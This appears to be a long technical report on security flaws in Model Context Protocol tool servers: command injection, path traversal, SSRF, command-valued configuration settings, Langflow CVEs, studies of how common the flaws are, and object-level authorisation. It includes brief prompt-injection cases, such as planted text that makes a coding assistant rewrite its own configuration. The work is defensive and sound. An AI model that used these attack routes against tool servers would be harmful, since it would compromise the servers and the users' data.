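Sun and colleagues observe that server developers often rely on the application and its model to construct safe arguments. If the application also trusts the model, nobody checks the arguments. The Model Context Protocol makes servers responsible for validation but can't enforce this.

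Libraries could do some of the checking. Sun and colleagues suggest that MCP frameworks should intercept every call and reject arguments that match known attack patterns. This would probably stop some careless attacks, but, as with PandasAI's keyword filter, an attacker can use something that isn't on the list. Checking every call against the tool's own schema would be more reliable for typed fields, and some MCP libraries already do this. The developer of command-executor-mcp-server handled calls in their own code, which declared "command" to be a string but never checked it.

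The shop should therefore put its checks in the order plugin's own handler and treat any earlier check as extra protection. As Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz point out, any such check protects the shop only if the call it approves is exactly the call that runs.

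## 2025 and 2026: commands, file paths and web addresses in tool servers

MCP let developers offer one tool to many AI applications, and the quickest way to make a tool was often to wrap an existing program. Sun and colleagues describe servers that wrap file systems, cloud databases, Git (which stores the history of a project's code) and Docker (which runs programs in isolated containers).

The wrapped programs were often safe in their original setting. A developer who runs Git on her own laptop gains nothing by hiding a second command in a file name, because she could type that command herself. When a tool runs Git, the file name may come from a stranger, but Git runs with the server's permissions. Web developers made the same mistake in the 1990s when they connected web forms to command-line programs.

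MCP standardises how a call reaches the handler but not what the handler does with the arguments. Many handlers join an argument to fixed text to make a command, a file path or a web address, much as the shop's handler did with its SQL query. Of the 1,856 tools in Shi and colleagues' sample, about 15% were mainly for web access, 6% for file access and 5% for running terminal commands. These tools appeared in many kinds of server, not only those for programmers.

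### Command injection

Suppose the shop makes its PDF invoices with a command-line converter, and the handler adds the customer's name to the command:

```python
subprocess.run("make-invoice --name " + name, shell=True)
```

With "shell=True", the operating system's shell interprets the finished text before starting the converter. The apostrophe in Ms O'Brien's name opens a quotation that never closes, so the shell returns an error. Other characters end one command and begin another, so an attacker could use them to run commands with the handler's permissions.

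Bytebot, an open-source agent that operates a desktop computer, had a command injection flaw in one of its 16 MCP tools. The tool, "computer_write_file", takes a file's contents in Base64, an encoding that uses only letters, digits and a few symbols, but takes the file's path as ordinary text. Sun and colleagues found that the handler put the path, unchecked, into a shell command that began with "sudo", which runs a command with administrator rights. Anyone who controlled the path could take over the container in which Bytebot ran. The tool's description did not indicate that it used a shell.

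The public records conflict on whether bytebot has a fix. NVD's *CVE-2026-30631 Detail* (2026) lists a version of the code from 11 September 2025 as vulnerable, while OSV's *CVE-2026-30631* (2026) lists the same version as the fix. Users should assume the flaw remains until they have checked the handler themselves.

The sound repair is to pass the arguments as a list and leave the shell out:

```python
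subprocess.run(["make-invoice", "--name", name])
```

The operating system now starts the converter directly and passes it the name as a single argument, including the apostrophe. This is similar to using a parameterised query in SQL. Sun and colleagues consider it the strongest defence they saw in MCP servers because it removes the opportunity for injection instead of trying to recognise hostile text.

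The developers of OpenClaw, another AI agent, adopted this repair. According to GitLab's advisory database, OpenClaw saved refreshed login details on a Mac by building a shell command that contained them, so a malicious login token could have added another command. The developers switched to a function that takes a list of arguments and doesn't start a shell.

An argument passed in a list can still do harm, because many programs treat text that begins with a dash as an option, and some options can run other programs or overwrite files. The handler should reject such values, or put them after a marker that ends the options if the program supports one. Even after the repair, bytebot's tool would have administrator rights and no check on the path, so it could still overwrite almost any file in the container.

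The model sometimes hinders an attack by changing the input it sends to a tool. When Sun and colleagues tested context-sync, a server whose Git tool put a path into a shell command, the model repeatedly cleaned up suspicious characters in the path before sending it. Their automated tool needed eight rounds to get a harmful value through. This is a poor defence, because an attacker can keep trying or bypass the model.

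The damage an injected command can do depends on where the handler runs. Bytebot's container gave the host computer some protection. BeyondMachines' *Command injection vulnerabilities reported in Claude Desktop extensions enabling remote code execution* describes three vulnerable extensions that connected Anthropic's desktop application to Chrome, iMessage and Apple Notes. These extensions were MCP servers that ran on the user's machine with no sandbox, so an injected command could read any file or change system settings.

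### Path traversal

In a file path, two dots mean "the folder above". If the shop's handler takes a file name from the caller and opens it in the folder "invoices" without checking it, the caller can use the dots to leave that folder and read other files. This flaw is called path traversal, and it is the one in lanhu-mcp's project number.

Langflow, an open-source tool for building AI agents and workflows, had a serious file-access flaw. IBM, which handles Langflow's vulnerability reports, described it in a bulletin of 31 July 2026, *Langflow is affected by security vulnerabilities in Model Context Protocol features*. A user with an account could request a file over MCP under a name that led out of the permitted folder, and could then read other people's documents, Langflow's database, and the secret that Langflow used to sign login tokens. Someone with that secret could probably forge a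 login as any other user. Version 1.11.0 fixed the flaw.

In the Langflow attack, the file name arrived in URL encoding, which replaces some characters with codes. A handler that looks for dots and slashes before decoding the name won't find them. Searching for forbidden characters is the wrong approach in any case. The handler should work out where the path really leads and then check that the place is allowed:

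```python
from pathlib import Path

folder = Path("/shop/invoices").resolve()
requested = (folder / filename).resolve()
if not requested.is_relative_to(folder):
    raise ValueError("No such invoice")
```

The function "resolve" makes the path absolute, removes the double dots, and follows any symbolic links, which are files that point to another location. The third step compares the result with the permitted folder. The handler must then open "requested", not the original name.

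Small changes to this code can break it. Some developers check whether the path begins with "/shop/invoices", but a neighbouring folder called "/shop/invoices-old" also passes that check. Others check the path before decoding or altering it, but Sun and colleagues stress that the check works only if it comes after every such change. Even the correct version leaves a short gap between checking and opening the file, in which someone who can create links inside the folder might swap in a link. The shop should therefore not let customers write to that folder, and should run the handler under an account that can read invoices and little else.

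Tools that write files need the same check, and mistakes in them can be worse because an attacker who can write anywhere may be able to replace a program's settings or a script that the computer will run later. *CVE-2026-33989* (2026), written by the person who found the flaw, describes path traversal in Mobile MCP, a phone automation server downloaded more than 60,000 times a month. Versions up to 0.0.48 let a caller write a file outside the intended folder.

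The shop doesn't need a file name from the model, because the tool can take a whole order number and the handler can add ".pdf" itself. The path check is for tools that have to let callers name files.

### Server-side request forgery

In an SSRF attack, an outside attacker asks the server to fetch an address that only the server can reach, such as an internal administration page. If the tool returns the page, the attacker can read it. Even if it doesn't, delays and errors may show which machines exist. IBM lists network mapping as a possible consequence of an SSRF flaw it fixed in Langflow 1.11.2.

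Markdownify, the web page converter, had this flaw (CVE-2025-5276) because it checked only that the address wasn't empty. A contributor later added two checks. The address had to start with "http" or "https", which ruled out schemes that make some clients open local files, and its host, the part that names the machine, couldn't be a private IP address. Shi and colleagues report that a user soon commented that these checks were minimal and inherited the weaknesses of the project they came from. The researchers therefore call the change a mitigation rather than a fix.

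Checks like these have two common gaps, one in how computers look up names and one in how they follow redirects.

Most web addresses contain a name, such as "courier.example", instead of an IP address. Before connecting, a program looks up the name's IP address in the Domain Name System (DNS). The domain's owner sets that IP address, so a name that looks public can lead to a private one. A handler that checks only the text of the web address won't detect this.

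Looking up the name before checking it is better but not enough, because the code that fetches the page normally looks the name up again, and the name's owner may have changed the address it points to by then. In the Markdownify code that Shi and colleagues reproduce, the handler checks the host and then passes the original web address to a separate conversion function, so the connection may go to an address the handler never checked. A safer handler looks up the name once, refuses it if any of the resulting addresses is private or otherwise reserved, and connects to the address it has just checked. It should use a well-maintained library to classify addresses, because there are more reserved ranges, and more ways to write them, than most developers expect.

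A website can redirect a request to a different address, and most web clients follow redirects automatically. The first address may pass every check while the second is inside the private network. The handler should either refuse redirects or check each new address as it checked the first.

A list of allowed destinations avoids most of this trouble. The shop uses only a few couriers, so its tool can accept a courier from a fixed list and a tracking code that must match a strict pattern, and the handler can build the web address itself. The handler should still refuse redirects, in case a courier's site forwards requests to arbitrary addresses.

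Markdownify can't use such a list, because people want it to convert pages from anywhere. For tools like this, the best addition is a firewall that stops the fetching program from reaching internal addresses. The firewall acts on the connection the program actually makes, so it still works when the handler has misread a web address or followed a redirect.

### When the setting is a command

OWASP warned in its 2023 entry about plugins that accept configuration strings. The warning became more important with MCP, because one ordinary MCP setting is a command to run.

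An application can connect to a tool server over a network, or it can start the server as a program on the same machine and exchange messages through the program's standard input and output ("stdio"). To start a local server, the application needs a command and its arguments, which usually come from a configuration file. This is reasonable on a personal computer, where the file's owner can already run any program. It becomes dangerous when a web application puts the same setting on a page that other people can reach, because a command they enter then runs on the web application's server.

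In April 2026 the security company OX Security reported that many products had done this. OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* covers 17 products, three of them unnamed, and sorts the flaws by how the attacker's command gets in:

| How the command gets in | Named products |
|---|---|
| The product accepts any command for starting a tool server | Langflow, GPT Researcher, LiteLLM, Agent Zero, LangBot, Fay, Bisheng, Jaaz, Langchain-Chatchat |
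| The product has a list of approved programs, but their options can run other commands | Upsonic, Flowise |
| Planted text makes a coding assistant change its own configuration | Windsurf |
| The settings page offers only remote servers, but the program behind it still accepts local ones | DocsGPT, Letta |

Upsonic and Flowise had nearly the same flaw as command-executor-mcp-server, which checked only the first word of a command. DocsGPT and Letta left an option off the web page but didn't disable it on the server, so an attacker could still use it by sending a request directly to the server.

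The cases differ in how much an attacker needs. LiteLLM and LangBot required an account, so the danger depends on who has one. Bisheng required one too, but let anyone register. GPT Researcher required no login, so an attacker could enter the command in its settings, or get someone who ran it locally to open a malicious web page. Windsurf needed no user approval after it processed the attacker's page. OX Security found that Claude Code, Cursor, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot asked the user for at least one approval before such a change, and their makers didn't regard the remaining risk as a vulnerability. OX Security objects that users may approve a change without understanding it, which is probably true of many people who approve several requests an hour.

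The evidence for the individual products is good. Twelve of the 17 have a CVE number, and for several the advisory traces the setting through the source code to the function that starts the program. LiteLLM released a fixed version, and DocsGPT and Letta patched their official websites, but Upsonic only added a warning. IBM's July bulletin confirmed the same kind of flaw in Langflow, which did not properly validate the command field in MCP server configurations. After the disclosure, OX Security found that other researchers had separately reported five similar flaws during 2025 and 2026.

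The widely repeated figure of 200,000 vulnerable servers is an extrapolation, and it is much less certain than the confirmed list of vulnerable products. The number of exposed installations is unknown, because a product's popularity doesn't show how many copies are reachable from outside, run an affected version, or let a stranger change the settings. A local tool server that its owner started with her own command isn't vulnerable in this way, even though it uses the same MCP code.

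### Who should prevent it

OX Security traces all these flaws to one cause in Anthropic's MCP software development kit, which starts whatever command it receives. Anthropic replied that this behaviour is by design. OX Security's list of rejected disclosures includes Anthropic's MCP, LangChain's MCP adapters, the FastMCP library, and projects from Amazon and NVIDIA.

The advisory lists three reasons vendors gave, without saying which vendors gave each one. Some said their system is meant to let users run code. Others said their code only carries messages, so developers who build on it are responsible for using it safely. Still others run the code in a sandbox, away from other users' data. OX Security accepts that a sandbox protects the data but points out that an attacker could still use the computing power, for instance to mine cryptocurrency.

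Anthropic has a strong argument about the function itself. The function's job is to start a program, and only in the product that uses it can anyone determine whether the command came from the computer's owner or from a stranger on a web page. Python's own function for starting programs is just as dangerous when used in the wrong place, and few people would call it a vulnerability in Python.

A flaw in OpenAI's Codex CLI, a command-line coding assistant, supports this division of blame. BeyondMachines' *Command injection flaw in OpenAI Codex CLI enables silent remote code execution* explains that Codex automatically started any MCP server named in a project's configuration file. So a developer who downloaded someone else's project and ran Codex in it would run that person's commands. The flaw received a CVE number as a fault in Codex. Starting a local server was normal, but Codex was wrong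 to treat a stranger's file as if the user had written it.

Filtering commands inside the kit probably wouldn't have helped much either. Langflow tried several filters that attackers could get around. According to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-12940* (2026), Langflow blocked dangerous environment variables (settings a program inherits when it starts) but missed three, which allowed code execution without a login. IBM's July bulletin includes another incomplete list of forbidden inputs and an incomplete filter on Docker's options that exposed files on the host computer.

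But "by design" is an incomplete answer when a dozen separate teams make the same mistake with the same function. The kit's maintainers share some responsibility for a mistake that many competent developers made, because they could warn of the danger in the function's name or require developers to enable local servers explicitly, without interfering with legitimate use. The main responsibility still lies with the developers of each product that let outsiders fill in the command, because only they can close that route completely.

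A product that needs this feature should let administrators define each local server in full, including its program, arguments and version, and let other users choose from that list. It should enforce this rule in its backend as well as on the settings page. If customers need to connect their own tools, the product can limit them to remote servers, but it will then fetch addresses that customers supply, so it will also need the SSRF defences.

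### Langflow's October flaws

OX Security described an attack on Langflow that exploited a failure of authentication and then a failure to control input. The attacker got a login token from a feature that logged visitors in automatically, then added a malicious tool server. Langflow has had trouble separating the two failures ever since.

IBM (2026) describes another such chain, CVE-2026-9198, in a bulletin of 2 July. Automatic login gave anyone on the network an administrator's token, and a second function then ran whatever code the caller submitted. Version 1.10.1 fixed this. In August the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited.

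IBM published a further bulletin on 28 October. The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026) lists its four Langflow flaws, which affect every version from 1.0.0 to 1.12.8:

| Flaw | Severity | Account needed | What an attacker could do | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-93680 | 9.8 | No | Bypass security restrictions | Authentication |
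| CVE-2026-110186 | 9.8 | No | Run any code on the server | Input |
| CVE-2026-110193 | 8.8 | Yes | Use the built-in assistant to create or submit code that runs system commands | Input |
| CVE-2026-110192 | 6.5 | Yes | Obtain sensitive information | Poorly protected credentials |

IBM describes one of the flaws as an incomplete fix to the automatic login control. It describes another as code execution without a login, "exploitable through model context protocol tool enumeration". Tool enumeration is the request that lists a server's tools. It shouldn't run anything, so IBM's description needs explanation.

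Trent (2026), in *MCP as the New Attack Surface*, describes a plausible attack path in Langflow. Earlier fixes had shortened the life of the automatic login token, but Langflow still issued one to anyone who asked. An attacker with that token could list Langflow's tools, find those that create and run workflows, and build a workflow containing Python code. IBM's description doesn't confirm every step, and Cornelißen (2026), in *Langflow*, notes that the bulletin is terser than the press reports about it.

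If Trent is right, the "input" flaw depends heavily on the authentication flaw. Langflow is supposed to run Python that its users write, so checking the code more carefully would be a poor substitute for checking who sent it. The assistant's flaw is more clearly about input, since a properly logged-in user with few permissions could exploit it. Another flaw that IBM disclosed that month is also more clearly about input. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-93674* (2026) reports that Langflow up to version 1.12.2 failed to neutralise special characters in system commands, and that an attacker needed no account to exploit this.

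A public module for Metasploit, a security testing toolkit, already uses the authentication bypass to connect to Langflow's MCP interface without a password and list the tools, but it doesn't run any code. Its author tested it with automatic login switched on, and IBM doesn't say in its bulletin whether servers with the feature switched off are also vulnerable. The Hacker News found neither of the two critical flaws in CISA's catalogue as of 30 October, though six older Langflow flaws were there.

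Version 1.13.0 fixed all four flaws and switched automatic login off by default. Cornelißen advises anyone whose server was open to the internet to also replace the keys stored on it, since upgrading doesn't protect keys an attacker has already copied. On 3 December IBM disclosed a flaw that also affects 1.13.0, in which a logged-in user could reach someone else's data, so administrators who upgraded in October now have to upgrade again. Intruder's *CVE-2026-127067* (2026) lists 1.13.1 as the first version with the fix, which separates user storage from workflow storage.

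## 2026: how common the flaws are

Cases such as bytebot and lanhu-mcp show that popular tool servers can have serious flaws, but not how likely any given server is to have one. Several groups tried to measure this in 2026, and their results range from well under 1% of servers to nearly all. Most of the difference comes from what they counted as a flaw and how they checked it.

### Flaws that people have reported

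Shi and colleagues collected their 53 disclosed vulnerabilities from NVD and the public issue trackers of popular MCP servers. Of these, 43 (81%) were taint-style, including 27 cases of command injection and nine of path traversal. An attacker would trigger 40 of the 53 through a tool call. The other 13 arise earlier, when a server registers its tools with an application.

*Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) analyses a separate dataset and also finds that reported flaws are concentrated in input validation. It cautions that conclusions about all MCP software would require larger datasets collected over a longer period.

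Reports are a poor guide to how common each kind of flaw is. Someone who finds a way to run commands on a server will probably report it, because the flaw is serious and easy to demonstrate. Fewer people will report a tool that writes unfiltered text to its own log. The 53 reports also can't be used to calculate a rate, because nobody knows how many servers people checked without finding a flaw.

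### Flaws confirmed by running them

Sun and colleagues require much stronger proof. Their system, VIPER-MCP, searches the source code for unchecked paths to a sink and identifies which tool each path belongs to. It then starts the server, has a model use that tool, and records whether the test value reaches the sink. A flaw counts as confirmed only if the call also has an observable harmful effect.

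In a scan of 39,884 code repositories, VIPER-MCP confirmed 106 new vulnerabilities, 67 of which had CVE numbers when the researchers published. Even if each was in a different repository, only 0.27% of the repositories had a confirmed flaw.

The true rate is almost certainly higher. VIPER-MCP covers command injection, SSRF and path traversal in servers written in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript. It doesn't check for SQL injection, login failures, information leaks or logic errors, and it excludes tools that are meant to run commands. The count of 106 also leaves out flaws that were already public. VIPER-MCP couldn't properly test some servers because they depend on outside services that the researchers couldn't provide.

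The researchers measured VIPER-MCP's error rates on 260 servers. It found a flaw in 120 of 130 servers known to be vulnerable, missing 7.7%, and raised no false alarms on 130 that two experts had judged safe. However, VIPER-MCP itself had discovered 67 of the vulnerable servers. If it found all of those again, it missed ten of the other 63, or about 16%. The researchers had also made sure that those 63 servers would run, which they couldn't do for every repository in the large scan.

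The number of flaws found also depends on which model prepares and scores the tests. In a separate comparison on the same 130 vulnerable servers, GPT-5.4-mini led to confirmed flaws on up to 88 servers, and Claude Haiku 4.5 on at most two, because it usually refused to help. A low count can therefore result from a model's refusals, even when the servers are unsafe.

### Flaws on live servers

Padilla tested servers running on the internet and found much higher rates. The software reported command injection on 38 of 414 servers (9%) and SSRF on 29 (7%). Padilla's "command injection" category includes SQL injection, which VIPER-MCP doesn't cover.

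These counts rely on indirect signals such as slow or unusually large replies, so some are probably wrong. Padilla confirmed 68 vulnerabilities by hand across all categories. If each was on a different server, they would affect 16% of the servers tested.

In the survey, Padilla found that 380 of the 414 servers (92%) lacked OAuth, a standard method of controlling access, but some of those servers required another kind of credential, such as an API key. In a scan on 21 July, 106 of 464 servers (23%) offered tools without requiring any credential.

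The sample was also small. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* (2026) counted 12,520 internet-facing MCP services on 28 April 2026 and more than 21,000 by 6 May. Censys had begun collecting this data only on 24 April, so better coverage may explain much of the increase. Padilla tested about 2% as many servers as Censys counted in May. Neither count includes servers that run on a user's own computer.

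### Flaws in combinations of tools

A check on one tool may not be enough if the same server offers another tool that can get around it. For example, a tool that runs commands may check the text of each command but not the contents of a script that a different tool saved earlier. Neither tool calls the other in the source code, so a scanner that examines them separately won't detect the connection.

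*Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents SCAN-MCP, a scanner for such combinations. A language model proposes ways data might pass from one tool to another, ordinary code filters out the implausible ones, and the model then drafts tests for the rest. The researchers ran it on 10,121 servers with 90,200 tools, collected between April and July 2025.

SCAN-MCP produced 27,123 reports, 31% of them about combinations of tools. The researchers didn't confirm most of these, but they checked all 150 reports for a sample of 100 servers and reproduced 124 (83%), including 19 of the 20 about combinations. In each of those 19, the full sequence of calls caused harm, but the last call alone didn't.

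Extrapolating the 83% to all 27,123 reports, which would give about 22,000 real flaws, would be risky because the sample differs from the whole collection in ways that could affect how many reports are right. SCAN-MCP made 1.5 reports per server in the sample, compared with 2.7 across the collection, and combinations made up 13% of reports in the sample, compared with 31% overall.

SCAN-MCP's sample contained 1.24 confirmed findings per server, more than 400 times VIPER-MCP's rate. SCAN-MCP looks for more kinds of problem, including weak access control and insecure design. Its threat model also lets an attacker reach a shell through any exposed tool that leads to one, while VIPER-MCP excludes tools meant to run commands.

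### What "253 vulnerabilities in 118 servers" means

One of the most prominent statistics in MCP security comes from an October news report, *Researchers Discover 253 Security Vulnerabilities Across 343 AI Agent Tools* (Divya, 2026). The report took the figure from *ToFu* (Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues, 2026), a separate study from *Agent Smith in Action*.

ToFu tests whether tools behave in the way their descriptions specify. For example, if a description limits a parameter to files inside a workspace, ToFu tries paths that lead outside it and checks whether the tool rejects them. It usually tests each tool for a minute, calling it directly rather than through a model. A model helps choose the checks and the starting inputs but doesn't decide whether a tool has failed.

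ToFu reported 508 possible bugs. The researchers reviewed them by hand, rejected 103 and merged 152 duplicates. That left 253 bugs on 118 of 273 servers (43%):

| Kind of bug | Number | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reflected output | 115 | The tool returns hostile text without making it safe to display |
| Path traversal | 64 | The tool reaches files outside its permitted folder |
| Log injection | 58 | Input can create false entries in the server's log |
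| SSRF | 7 | The tool fetches an address it should refuse |
| Data exfiltration | 5 | The tool sends data somewhere it shouldn't |
| Command injection | 3 | Input runs as a command |
| Leftover temporary file | 1 | The tool fails to delete a file it created |

About two-thirds of the bugs are reflected output or log injection. Reflected output can be dangerous if a web page displays the result, but may do little harm otherwise. So the study doesn't show that an attacker could take over 43% of servers.

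Remote MCP's *The "S" in Tool Calling stands for Security* mentions headlines claiming that over 43% of MCP servers are vulnerable to command injection. That figure covers command injection alone, and its similarity to the earlier one is a coincidence. ToFu found command injection on at most three servers, or about 1%.

ToFu's rate also depends on which servers are counted. The researchers ran at least one tool on each of 417 servers but kept only the 273 where some tool accepted a hostile test input without an error, which isn't always a flaw. Dividing by all 417 would lower the rate from 43% to 28%. But many of the excluded servers needed a password or an outside service, so they might also have shown flaws if they had been fully set up.

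ToFu also missed some bugs. The researchers ran much longer tests on 34 servers, and 22 of the 253 bugs appeared only in those tests. Longer tests on the other servers would probably have found more. In another experiment, they switched on every check for every tool and found 13 real bugs that ToFu had missed.

During testing, one server deleted files outside its workspace, another closed terminal sessions it hadn't opened, and a third started processes without limit. It is therefore safer to test tool servers this way on a machine that contains nothing valuable.

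### The same servers under different tests

Ananto and colleagues ran several other methods on the same 273 servers, so the different results in this table can't come from different samples:

| Method | Reason for flagging a server | Servers flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIPER-MCP, both stages | A model's tool call had a harmful effect | 11 | 4% |
| Cisco MCP Scanner | Risky wording, or code that doesn't match its description | 46 | 17% |
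| VIPER-MCP, code search only | An apparently unchecked path leads to a sink | 48 | 18% |
| ToolFuzz | A tool fails or gives a wrong answer when a model uses it | 92 | 34% |
| CodeQL | Code breaks a general security rule | 95 | 35% |
| ToFu | Researchers confirmed a bug by hand | 118 | 43% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | The model judges a tool vulnerable | 119 | 44% |
| Any method except ToFu | At least one of the reasons above | 198 | 73% |

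A company could cite a reported figure of either 4% or 73% for the same software. Only ToFu's figure and VIPER-MCP's 4% are based on flaws observed in running tools. The other figures mostly count warnings, and ToolFuzz's include ordinary failures with no security consequences.

VIPER-MCP and ToFu also differ in whether they test a server through a model or call it directly. On one server, VIPER-MCP found a possible SSRF flaw by searching the code but didn't confirm it, because the model called the tool with an ordinary public address. ToFu found the flaw by sending forbidden addresses directly. ToFu's result is more relevant to a server that accepts calls from strangers, and VIPER-MCP's to one that only a model can call, although an attacker may get many attempts.

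Judgments about what a tool is for can also change the result. Four of VIPER-MCP's 11 confirmed cases involved tools that are supposed to run code or commands from the caller. Sun and colleagues' own rule excludes these, which leaves seven servers, or under 3%.

### How reliable the scanners are

Chen, An and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking MCP Security*, tested existing scanners on the largest collection of runnable MCP servers so far. The collection contains 64,611 distinct servers, more than 37,000 of which can be tested while running. The scanners rated 96.89% of servers as risky, but fewer than half of the sampled alerts were correct. The scanners also disagreed with one another.

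This doesn't mean that fewer than half of the servers have flaws, because one server can have many alerts. Suppose each alert has a 40% chance of being right, independently of the others. A server with five alerts then has a

$$1 - 0.6^5 \approx 92\%$$

chance of having at least one real problem. In practice, alerts on one server often come from the same mistaken rule, so the chance may be much lower. The safest conclusion is that the 96.89% figure says little about how many servers are vulnerable.

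Zha and colleagues checked the reports of several scanners on their sample of 100 servers:

| Scanner | Reports | Confirmed | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco's scanner, comparing code with descriptions | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| Semgrep, which uses fixed rules | 141 | 27 | 19% |
| A.I.G., a model-based scanner from Tencent | 191 | 70 | 37% |
| A language model given the raw code | 126 | 64 | 51% |
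| SCAN-MCP | 150 | 124 | 83% |
| SCAN-MCP without its filters | 519 | 168 | 32% |

Semgrep often flagged dangerous functions that an attacker couldn't reach, and A.I.G. sometimes reported ordinary error messages as leaks. SCAN-MCP did best, though the researchers who built it also ran the comparison. Some of SCAN-MCP's unconfirmed reports may also be right, because the researchers couldn't set up every login or storage service that the servers needed.

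As the last row shows, the filters removed hundreds of false or unproven reports, but also 44 that the researchers could confirm. A.I.G. found 43 real flaws in single tools that SCAN-MCP had missed. A developer who relied on SCAN-MCP alone would waste less time on false reports but leave some flaws in place.

In Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All*, an AI agent searched 19,000 MCP servers and flagged 17,558 vulnerabilities, an average of nearly one per server. A second agent removed the obvious mistakes, leaving just over 15,000. Trend Micro then gave a random sample of 2,287 to an agent built on another model, which accepted only 438 (19%). At that rate, it would have accepted about 2,900 of the 15,000, and people would still have had to check them.

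A developer can use a scanner to find code that deserves a closer look, but a clean result doesn't prove the code is safe. A general scanner has no information about the limits on the shop's own fields, such as the maximum refund, so the shop would still need to test them.

### Repairs and abandoned servers

A flaw can stay dangerous long after it is published. Shi and colleagues found that fixes took an average of 37.3 days from the first public report. Flaws still unfixed when the study ended had been public for an average of 92.3 days, which understates how long they will last.

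Developers had tried to repair 41 of the 53 flaws, but four of those 41 (9.8%) were still exploitable afterwards. They had not tried to repair the other 12, so attackers could still use 16 flaws (30%). Developers had replied to the reports for nine of the 12 unrepaired flaws.

The average repair changed 204 lines of code in three or four files. That is surprisingly large, since replacing a shell command with a list of arguments may take only a few lines. Some developers probably had to fix the same mistake in several places, and a few large rewrites could also have raised the average. In 19 of the 41 repairs, developers replaced the unsafe operation with a safer one, and in 17 they tried to clean the input. Three repairs removed the feature, and two isolated it.

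Many tool servers are the work of one person, who may no longer maintain them. Padilla found that some developers fixed a flaw within a day, some didn't answer for weeks, and others had abandoned their code although copies were still running on the internet. Many projects listed no security contact, so Padilla sometimes had to reach the developer through the public issue tracker.

People can also keep installing an abandoned server, because its code usually remains available. The unrepaired command-executor-mcp-server, for example, still has a page in a directory of MCP servers. The figures above give little information about such projects. Ananto and colleagues, for instance, excluded archived repositories and those with fewer than ten stars on GitHub.

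In Padilla's survey, 193 of the 464 servers online on 21 July were gone three days later. Many were probably experiments, and their disappearance doesn't necessarily make them safe, because the same code may return at a different address. The 41 servers that Padilla's software had rated most dangerous were more likely to stay online (only nine disappeared), and Padilla suggests that people were using them for real work.

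### What the studies don't measure

The studies that confirmed flaws did so in public reports, in test environments or through careful probes of live servers, but none measured how often criminals exploit free-form tool inputs or how much damage this causes.

There is some evidence that attackers are interested in MCP servers. SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors hostile internet traffic, describes scanners searching the whole internet for live ones. These scanners send the message that opens an MCP session and wait for a reply. Some of this traffic comes from researchers, since Padilla's survey began in the same way. But alongside these messages, SANS saw attempts to find AI assistants' configuration files and credentials, which an ordinary survey would have little reason to collect.

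The Langflow flaws in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities are stronger evidence, but the one CISA added in August 2026 depended on automatic login, so it doesn't show how often attackers succeed through an unchecked text field. Victims may also not notice an attack, or may keep it private.

The studies that confirmed flaws also didn't compare strict and loose schemas in otherwise similar tools, so they don't measure how much typed and range-checked parameters reduce the number of exploitable flaws in practice. Individual cases are good reasons to use such parameters. For example, a whole-number field would have stopped the attack on lanhu-mcp. But there are too few of these cases to estimate the average benefit.

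Simply comparing strict tools with loose ones could mislead, because a developer who writes a careful schema probably writes a careful handler too. Some constraints may also vary too little between tools to allow a comparison. In the earlier survey of 5,778 tools, every schema accepted undeclared fields, so there was no stricter group.

A fairer test would use two copies of the same server. In one copy, researchers would replace the text parameters with typed fields and make the server enforce their limits, leaving the rest of the handler unchanged. They would then run the same tests on both copies and count the exploitable flaws. They would also need to check that both copies could still do the same legitimate work, since a tool that rejects every call would show no exploitable flaws in these tests.

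## Valid arguments, unauthorised actions and fields that must stay open

Ms O'Brien wants a 12-dollar refund on order 4417 but types 4418, which is her neighbour's order. The model copies the number faithfully into the plugin's three fields:

```json
{"order_number": 4418, "action": "refund", "refund_cents": 1200}
```

The call passes every check in the schema: the order number is a whole number in the permitted range, the action is on the list, and the amount is below the 50-dollar limit. A handler that checks nothing else will refund the wrong order, whether the call results from a mistake like Ms O'Brien's or comes from a thief.

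*The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026), a study of agents that disclose private information, names these two properties. A call has "syntactic validity" if it fits the tool's schema. It has "semantic authorization" if the rules allow that operation, with that information, for that task and destination. A tighter schema can't fix the refund problem, because 4418 is a valid number even when the neighbour sends it.

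### Checking the caller against the order

Security specialists call this flaw broken object-level authorisation. *AuthProbe* (2026), which presents a tool for finding it, says the flaw exists if a caller $a$ with no right to an object $o$ can receive $o$ by presenting their own credentials with its identifier. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* describes a public chatbot that has this flaw because it looks up any order by its number without checking who owns it.

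The shop's handler can prevent it like this:

1. The customer logs in on the shop's website, and the application sends a signed token with each call, separately from the model's arguments.
2. The handler checks the signature. It also checks that the login service issued the token for this particular server, as the Model Context Protocol requires, so that a token for some other service won't work here.
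3. The handler reads the customer's identity from the token and looks for an order that matches both values:

```sql
SELECT paid_cents, refunded_cents FROM orders
WHERE order_number = ? AND customer_id = ?
```

4. If the database finds nothing, the handler replies that there is no such order.
5. For a refund, the handler compares the amount with what the customer paid, minus any earlier refunds.

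The same rule applies to identifiers that the server issues, such as the number of a shopping basket. The Model Context Protocol specification describes such an identifier as "a name, not a capability", and advises servers to check the caller's authorisation each time a caller sends one. If a server has no login, anyone who knows the identifier can use it, so it should be hard to guess and should expire.

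A developer can test the check by logging in as two customers, listing each one's orders, and then requesting the other customer's orders from each account. *AuthProbe* warns that a "success" status doesn't prove a leak, because some services return a generic page with that status when they refuse a request. The developer has to confirm that the reply contains the other customer's order.

Common agent frameworks leave it to the developer to check whether the values in a tool call are authorised. Mellafe Zuvic read the public code of LangChain, LlamaIndex and Stripe's toolkit for payment agents. All three let a developer choose which tools the model can call, but none checks the values by default. Stripe's toolkit can restrict the model to certain actions and use a key with limited rights, but within those limits it forwards whatever amount, customer and payment the model supplied. Mellafe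 Zuvic treats this as a design choice, not a vulnerability, which seems fair, since a general framework can't know who owns a particular order. A developer could still see a list of permitted tools and wrongly assume that the framework handles authorisation.

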